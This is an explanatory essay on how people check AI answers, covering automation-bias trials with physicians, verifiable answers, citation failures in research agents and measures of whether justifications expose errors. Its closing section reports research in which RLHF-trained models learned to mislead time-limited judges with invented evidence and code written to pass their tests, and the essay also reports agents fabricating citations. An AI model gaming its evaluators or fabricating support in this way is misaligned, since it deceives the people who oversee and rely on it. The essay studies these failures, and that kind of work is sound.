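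Checking less also makes sense when the reviewer could not improve on the answer. A tourist who can't read Japanese gains little from checking a translated menu, and a mistake means one disappointing lunch. The same tourist would be unwise to accept a translated allergy warning unchecked, because a mistake could be serious and someone at the restaurant can confirm it in a minute. Complacency is hard to defend in most AI use because people check less without knowing the error rate for the kind of question they are asking. Unlike a pilot's instruments, which have a documented failure rate, a chatbot may do very well on one question and badly on the next.

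### What readers conclude from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can spot doubtful answers from the text. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini for trivia. All three models are several generations old. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

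| | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they missed most of the information in the token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap: readers' estimates of accuracy were further from the truth than the models' own, mostly because readers overestimated it. Among readers of GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error was about 0.29. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly had almost the same error as the others, and there was no good evidence that they were better at spotting wrong answers.

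The size of the calibration gap depends on the choice of questions. The researchers wanted to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they picked unusually many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50–63% of the questions correctly. A reader who expected the models to be as accurate as they are in everyday use would therefore look overconfident. This problem affects the discrimination gap less, because that gap depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

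In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers were more confident after long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra text didn't help them find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

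Readers did respond to expressions of doubt. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. So people can take a model's uncertainty into account if the text conveys it, but the models' default explanations mostly did not. Today's models may convey more of their uncertainty, though the confident errors in the tests described earlier suggest that the problem remains.

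### Doctors with planted errors

Unlike the trivia readers, physicians have expertise and something at stake, and a randomised trial in Pakistan examined whether training protects them from accepting wrong AI answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Along with their usual resources, they all had diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for 22 physicians, and gave the other 22 error-free recommendations.

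Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with the planted errors scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Over all six cases, the first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group with the planted errors and 90.5% in the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the results include people who never saw the bad advice.

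If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted difference on those cases would be about 28 points. That is a large effect for people who had just spent 20 hours learning about such mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, tested a way to reduce this effect.

The trial compared physicians who received some wrong AI advice with physicians who received error-free AI advice, so it does not measure whether bad advice is worse than none. Some of the 14-point difference may come from the correct advice that the first group lacked on the three cases with errors. A physician who recognised and ignored all three errors would still have had to solve those cases alone. The title attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but the design can't separate the effect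 of following wrong advice from the effect of going without good advice.

A separate trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan gives an indirect baseline for diagnosis without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians diagnosed up to six cases with or without a language model. Those without it scored 42.6%, compared with 73.3% for the physicians who received flawed advice in the first trial. The cases, the grading or the physicians probably differed between the trials, since physicians with the model scored 71.4% in the second, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9% in the first. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an AI with errors in half its cases is better than none.

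Mistakes in half the cases make the average harm much greater than it would be with a model that errs in one case out of 20. But each error could do less harm, because a physician who has just noticed one mistake may check the next case more carefully. The trial therefore doesn't show how many errors doctors would catch if errors were rare.

### Who checks, and what overreliance looks like

Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study they reviewed measured whether people relied on AI answers, but few directly measured whether people doubted or checked them. When a study measures only reliance, researchers cannot tell someone who checked a wrong answer and missed the error from someone who never checked.

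Yazan and colleagues recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers, and most participants looked at non-AI pages either every time or never. In statistical models, the variation came from differences between people, with practically none from differences between questions. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer other pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it, but they searched more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

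People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The same was true of people more familiar with the topic, perhaps because feeling that they knew the subject made them accept a plausible answer more readily. People who knew more about chatbots and AI did better when the answer was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that praised the question and added emojis. When the answer was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of participants who used the neutral version, although both groups checked about equally often.

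Showing uncertainty can make checking more selective. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw a confidence indication for the whole answer did less outside checking when the answer was right than when it was wrong, which is what a reviewer with limited time should do. The effect depended on the format, and people who saw an indication for relations within the answer did less checking.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people's clicks, scrolling and typing. They had 77 participants use a GPT-4 chatbot to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, such as a wrong admission price. For the summary and the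 trip, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors that ended up in a participant's work.

In the trip task, the people who kept the most errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People with low overreliance were also more likely to read the task page before turning to the chatbot. One wrote of having "a rough outline in my mind". In the ranking task, people with low overreliance read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items themselves, while those with high overreliance went back to it for each item.

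A smaller group of nine hesitated over the ranking, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its wrong answer. They were checking with the same chatbot that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it to defend its mistakes. Real models do not always defend their mistakes, and may correct themselves when challenged.

These patterns are correlations, and copying a paragraph is not careless if someone has already checked it. The setting also encouraged reliance, since participants had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot and take the work seriously or risk lower pay.

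### Rejecting right answers

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen that it was more accurate than the human.

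In other experiments, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite. Laypeople often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if people start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it quickly after seeing an error. People are also more willing to accept a machine's advice on factual and routine matters than on moral or emotional ones.

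Both tendencies appear with language models. In the second Pakistani trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could use it. The physicians missed a good deal of correct help, whether by not asking, asking badly or overruling the answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result among the general public. People who used language models to identify a medical condition did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

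In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer when they rated the question as too hard for it. When the answer was right, the odds of accepting it were about a fifth as high for each one-standard-deviation rise in that rating. People gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided to disagree. Still, a reviewer who misjudges which questions are hard for a model will reject right answers and can accept wrong ones on questions that look easy.

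In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they changed it, the model had been right in only 39% of cases, compared with about half overall, but their own answers were right only 33% of the time. They could often tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing enough to find a better one.

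## What makes an answer easy or hard to check?

People can sometimes tell whether an answer is right even if they couldn't have produced it themselves, because some answers take far less work to check than to find. To split 8,633 into two factors by hand, someone might try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed only at the 24th, 89. Someone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. This check works no matter how confident the model sounded or how it found the numbers.

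A mathematical result from July 2026 has the same asymmetry on a much larger scale. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's rates of change determine its Jacobian determinant. If this is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends different points to different places as long as the points are close enough together. The conjecture is that such a map sends different points to different places however far apart the points are.

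On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables that came out of work with Claude Fable 5. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao writes out the counterexample, a polynomial map, in full. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm in a few minutes that it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Confirming that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra but no new ideas. Finding the map was much harder. More than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Checking was so quick that Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification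 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, could date their computer-checked verification to the day of the announcement.

A proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have been harder to check than a counterexample, because a single gap can invalidate a proof. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, forwarded an announcement that the two-variable case had been solved. *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*, a blog post about the same claim, warned that there had already been many false proofs. In 2026 Tao still listed the two-variable case as open.

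*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the asymmetry with a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace the path without solving the maze. But a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out, and an AI that says there is no way out has no path to draw. A small change to the question can also make the answer harder to check. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person needs the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to one.

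Answers that people can check reliably are useful even when most of them are wrong. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, a person working alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right. The person accepts the right answers and solves the other questions alone, so together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)h.

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%. These figures assume that the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest, and they leave out the time the person spends checking the 90% of AI answers that are wrong.

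### Answers without a shortcut

Many answers people want from language models can't be checked with anything as simple as a single multiplication. If a model gives a new restaurant a 70% chance of surviving two years, a reviewer can check the rents and sales figures behind the forecast, but has to wait two years for the outcome. Even then, one closure wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical loan applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on the applications could show which borrower would repay.

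Advice mixes facts with the aims of the person who asked. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city can check the salary and housing costs there, but will never see how their life would have gone if they had chosen differently.

A summary's accuracy is much easier to check than its completeness. A reviewer can compare each sentence with the passage it came from, but must read the whole document to find out whether the summary left out something important, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

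Claims that nothing relevant exists are easy to refute but hard to confirm. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post written days after the discovery of the Jacobian counterexample, describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and that the problem remained open. A single link was enough to refute this, but no link could have proved it if it had been true. A reviewer can ask for a narrower claim, such as that a search of two named databases for certain words on a certain date found nothing, which someone else can check by repeating the search.

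How easy an answer is to check depends on the reader as well as the answer. Fok and Weld draw on older research by Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos on how one member of a group convinces the others that a solution is correct. The group needs a shared language and enough information, and members who couldn't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who has the solution needs the time, ability and motivation to demonstrate it. Someone who can compute a determinant can check the Jacobian counterexample quickly, but other people have to rely on that person's judgement.

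### Checking a factual answer claim by claim

Most factual answers are a mixture of claims that are easy and hard to check. Suppose a town councillor asks a model whether a lower speed limit has made the streets safer, and gets this invented answer:

> The town cut the limit on residential streets to 20 mph in 2022 (council notice). Injuries there fell from 240 a year to 180, a drop of 33% (road safety report). No study has found that 20 mph limits delay ambulances.

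The councillor starts by splitting the text into single claims, including the one that the wording only implies.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The limit on residential streets is now 20 mph | The council notice |
| The change came in 2022 | The council notice |
| Injuries on those streets fell from 240 a year to 180 | The road safety report |
| This is a drop of 33% | Arithmetic |
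| No study has found that such limits delay ambulances | Nothing completely, though a search can help |
| The lower limit caused the drop (implied) | A comparison with streets where the limit stayed the same |

Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps keep readers from trusting an unsupported claim because the one beside it is supported. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research systems, includes the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million" in its instructions for an AI citation checker. A source that mentions only the launch partially supports this sentence. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI research reports, has a similar rule and tells its checker to keep every date, scale, denominator and qualification. The word "there" in the councillor's answer is one such qualification, because it limits the injury figures to residential streets.

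Next, the councillor checks that each source exists. The notice opens, but the link to the report leads to an error page. This doesn't prove that the model invented the report, since web pages move. The councillor looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and finds one. If there were no copy, the councillor could try searching for the report's title. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that referred to real papers got the title right more often than any other detail, and the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, least often. Under CompareDR's rules, failing to obtain a source is not evidence against the claim.

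Then the councillor checks whether the sources support the claims. According to the notice, the council voted for the change in 2022, but the new signs went up in January 2023, so the answer's date is wrong. The report does give 240 injuries on these streets in 2022 and 180 in 2023. CompareDR has its checker judge the citation and the fact separately, and support from other sources doesn't make up for a bad citation. A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The councillor may still use that claim, but should trust the answer's other citations less.

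The councillor also looks for omissions. The row below the injury figures in the report shows that injuries fell by 22% even on roads where the limit had not changed. The answer left this out, and the omission matters more than the wrong date because most of the drop may have had another cause.

An answer is easier to check if the reader decides what a good one should contain before reading it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, uses a checklist for each question, fixed before grading begins. For a question about whether a certain kind of therapy can slow Alzheimer's disease, the checklist requires an answer to acknowledge that no such therapy has yet entered a trial for the disease. When AI judges used these checklists instead of scoring answers on general qualities, the correlation between their scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges agreed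 more, but they could all overlook the same thing. A councillor's checklist for the speed limit might include other roads, more than one year of data, and cost, and the first item would have led to the missing row.

Readers can't notice every omission in an answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about food from a database and shows which terms it looked up. When someone asked why spinach was good for gout, the list contained gout but not spinach, which showed that the system had never searched for spinach. A user could notice this omission because the question mentioned spinach. But after watching six people with food-science experience use an improved version, Lee and colleagues concluded that users can't verify information missing from both the search results and their own knowledge.

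Recomputing figures is usually the easiest check. A fall from 240 to 180 is 60 out of 240, or 25%. The model seems to have divided by 180, which gives 33%. Experts make such mistakes too. Tao's post gives the number of cancelling coefficients as 1,299, but the formula beside it comes to 1,329. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

Finally, the councillor can independently work out one part of the answer that would change the decision. The councillor might count the injuries on a few streets from police records, or spend half an hour searching for studies of ambulance times. A short search that finds nothing doesn't show that no study exists. The corrected answer is that injuries fell by 25% on the streets with the new limit and by 22% elsewhere, which is much weaker evidence for the limit than the original answer seemed to provide.

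### How often citations fail in AI research reports

AI research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. The easiest thing to measure is whether their links work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3–13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine and so had probably never existed. The archive may have missed some real pages, which would make the second range too high.

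Long reference lists were no more reliable. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited an average of 113 links per question and had the highest share of apparently invented ones, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent cited 41, of which 3.5% were apparently invented. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20%, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but most of a sample of these were accessible.

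A link checker can't detect when a real source doesn't support the claim. Jeong audited 4,863 citations from AI agents and found that only 0.7% led to no real paper. An AI judge rated 15.9% of the rest as not supporting the claim, and a judge from another model family rated 10.6% that way. Human experts have not yet checked these ratings. By these figures, a link checker would have caught about 35 bad citations and missed roughly 500 to 770. One agent stated a vaccine's long-term efficacy roughly correctly but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

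Other tests found the same kinds of failure. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that readers could not use the citations to verify 10–20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports. One report said an investigation closed in February 2024 and cited a real British government page, which gave the date as 3 November. Another made a true claim about a company takeover but cited a web address that had apparently never existed. In a comparison in *BizSage* (2026), the system InternAgent-1.5 invented only five citations in twenty papers, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system, which invented none, ran the comparison.

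A source is especially hard to judge when it is on the right topic but has the wrong facts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) asked AI judges whether a source was relevant to a claim and, separately, whether it supported the facts. The judges disagreed about relevance most often when the source was on topic but factually wrong. People who skim a source for familiar words may well have the same difficulty.

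*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. It examined 20 reports from each of three leading open-source research systems and measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources fully support them. It also traced the causes of the failures. Some statements had no basis in the material the system had collected. Others were supported by that material, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the system had relied on a note that had lost its own source. Multiplying the share of unsupported sentences by the share of failures with no basis gives a rough estimate of the share of these sentences that the system made up.

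| System | Citation recall | Failures with no basis in the material | Estimated share of sentences with no basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | about 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent seems to make up no more of its content than AI-Q does, but its citations are much worse, partly because its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. Such a report may be mostly accurate, but a reader can't confirm that without redoing the research. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. An AI judge made these classifications, and it agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

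Hirsch and colleagues also found that components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences, while an AI-Q component that summarised several documents together did so in 62%. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with sentences that combine sources. Even a perfect citation score doesn't show that the source itself is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no test that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

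Checking references can also produce false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) retracts its own earlier finding that 17% of the references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. Most of that figure came from software errors in extracting and classifying the references, and a new audit of 50 surveys put the rate at about 0.14%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, similarly found that most suspicious references were ordinary citation errors or valid variants, though 30 across 14 papers were invented. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

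### When a justification helps

A reviewer who has no time for all this may turn to the model's own explanation of its answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare two similar-looking explanations, each a highlighted passage of text. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If the question is whether a film review is positive and the AI highlights praise for the special effects in a review that goes on to call the film terrible, the reader learns why the AI said "positive" but not whether it was right.

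Explanations of the second kind can lead a reader to accept a wrong answer because the AI gives a credible reason for it, as with the film review, or to reject a right answer because the reason is bad. A reader who avoids the second mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks from published studies, which shows whether a person with an AI did better than either alone. In five of the tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, the explanation made it possible to verify the answer, and all five showed this gain. In the other 24 it didn't, and only three of those showed the gain. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks when the results were already available, and deciding whether an explanation makes verification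 possible takes some judgement. In some of the five successful tasks, people could also question the AI interactively, which may have helped in other ways.

On this view, it doesn't matter much for a single decision whether the explanation describes how the model really reached its answer. A model could find 89 and 97 by luck and then present the multiplication, and the reader would still have all the evidence needed. The real process matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next question. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation that misrepresents the process can hide how a model fails.

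### Measuring whether justifications expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned the question into a measurement, which they call error verifiability. A rater, either a person or another model, first judges whether an answer is right from the question and the answer alone. A rater then judges it with the model's justification as well. This gives four groups of answers, and the justification has a different job in each:

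| | Rater accepts the bare answer | Rater rejects the bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Expose the error | Avoid talking the rater into the error |
| Answer is right | Avoid raising false doubts | Convince the rater |

The score, v_bal, is the average of the shares of correct judgements in the four groups once raters see the justification:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

False positives (FP) are wrong answers that the rater accepted without the justification, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that the rater rejected. False negatives (FN) are right answers that the rater rejected, and true positives (TP) are right answers that the rater accepted. A perfect score is 1. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 however accurate the model is, because they judge all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly.

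Zhu and colleagues studied how people use justifications by recruiting 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The students each judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems, eight with a justification and eight without, from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications (127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9% with them (123 of 152). This difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that justifications do harm. It suggests that they didn't help much, but the students had little room to improve, because most could evidently work out whether an answer was right within the three or four minutes allowed, without pen and paper.

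Justifications did help raters that had not reasoned about the answer themselves. Three small AI models that had to reply immediately were right 55.0% of the time when shown only the answer and 84.8% when also shown the justification. When they could reason first, they were right 85.0% of the time without it.

Zhu and colleagues then used these three models as raters to compare justifications from seven other models. More accurate models mostly had lower scores. Their results on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, include the following:

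| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Correct judgements on wrong answers (accepted / rejected without justification) | Correct judgements on right answers (rejected / accepted without justification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% / 84.4% | 40.5% / 89.0% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% / 35.3% | 85.3% / 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% / 27.5% | 93.2% / 99.5% |

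When given DeepSeek-V3's justifications, the raters accepted nearly every answer, including most of the right answers they had doubted and most of the wrong answers they had rejected. Zhu and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they grow more persuasive, but their errors do not become easier to detect.

The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors may be on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting answers by whether the rater was right without the justification controls only crudely for difficulty, because it puts all questions into two groups. A fairer test would compare the models' justifications for the same wrong answers to the same questions. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct answers that the answer key or the grading software marked wrong, and these would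 make up a larger share of a strong model's errors.

The mathematics tests also provide very little data on the best models' errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.5% of competition problems correctly, which leaves about three wrong answers in a sample of 200. Llama4-Maverick, a capable model, did not fit the pattern on these tests. It was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of all seven models, 0.833.

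The raters' instructions may have made the justifications look more misleading than they were. The raters could reason before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justification immediately, because their judgments matched the students' best under this setup. When the raters could also reason about the justifications, their accuracy on the problems from the student study rose from 84.8% to 90.8%. A careful human reader might therefore catch more errors than these scores suggest. Also, none of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026.

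Changing the style of a justification didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language, and all three versions lowered the scores on school arithmetic problems. Rewording the least confident answers to sound unsure typically raised the score by less than 0.02, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong.

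Two methods that added information worked better, at least for three small models. In mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative solutions and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly because raters caught more wrong answers. The same method did not help consistently with factual questions, perhaps because raters can't tell from a disagreement about a fact which version is true. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the justification and marked the ones it judged false or could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. Zhu and colleagues call this checker an oracle, but it can be wrong too, and a reader who simply trusts its marks is still relying on an AI without checking it.

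## Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Wrong answers may be convincing partly because of how developers train models. Most language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes them more likely to write the kind of answer people approve of. If those people can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

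### From ratings to training

RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Having people judge every answer during training would cost too much, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In a common version, the scores predict that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

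1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance.

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. No step checks whether an answer is true, so truth counts only if raters noticed it and the reward model learned to predict what they noticed. Companies therefore add other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among these.

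Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 20 are wrong but convincing and 30 are obviously wrong. Raters in a hurry approve the right answers and the convincing wrong ones, 70 in all. If training removes the obviously wrong answers and keeps the others in the same proportions, the next 100 answers will include about 71 right ones and 29 convincing wrong ones. The error rate falls from 50% to 29%, but the share of errors these raters catch falls from 60% to zero, because training has already removed the kind they would have caught. Of the answers they accept, 29% are wrong both before and after training.

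If people approve an invented quotation as readily as a real one, a model can gain approval without becoming more accurate.

### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model solved problems in Python. Both models are now several generations old.

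The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

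The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The readers had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Before → after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
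|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but judges accepted 24.1 percentage points more of their wrong answers in the first reading setup and 18.3 points more in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. On these questions in the reading task, both versions picked the same wrong option, and only their arguments differed. Reduced effort by the judges doesn't explain the rise either, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer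 on the trained model's code.

After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

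As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF's algorithm, caused the misleading behavior. Developers can reward correctness only when they know the right answers, but they can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

### What the reward model could not see

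Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was correct.

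The language model received only the beginning of each story, because the software cut the text to roughly a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. When they reran the original training, the model by the end gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

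They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. Both models saw the whole story, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model had to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from seeing the full text. However, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed.

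They did not repeat the human study or rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the 24.1-point rise. For programming, they examined the setup without retraining the model. The software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately. People with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without access to the article imitates a realistic reviewer. They added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so, so they still regard the deception as unintended.

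The reply is a better defense of the reward model than of the shortened stories. Many people do approve answers without opening the source, and a reward model that never sees the source imitates them reasonably well. But a language model that can't see the evidence has little chance of becoming more accurate, so it can raise its score mainly by arguing more convincingly. The 24.1-point result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to supply the documents. The programming result is better evidence because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but a reward for passing two easy tests is unusually weak.

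The corrected run doesn't settle the question either, because it left 28% of the answers wrong and nobody measured whether people could spot them. As in the example of the 100 answers, accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch. Despite its broader title, the original experiment establishes only that when the reward takes no account of the evidence, RLHF can produce wrong answers that paid and experienced judges accept much more often, even with the evidence in front of them.

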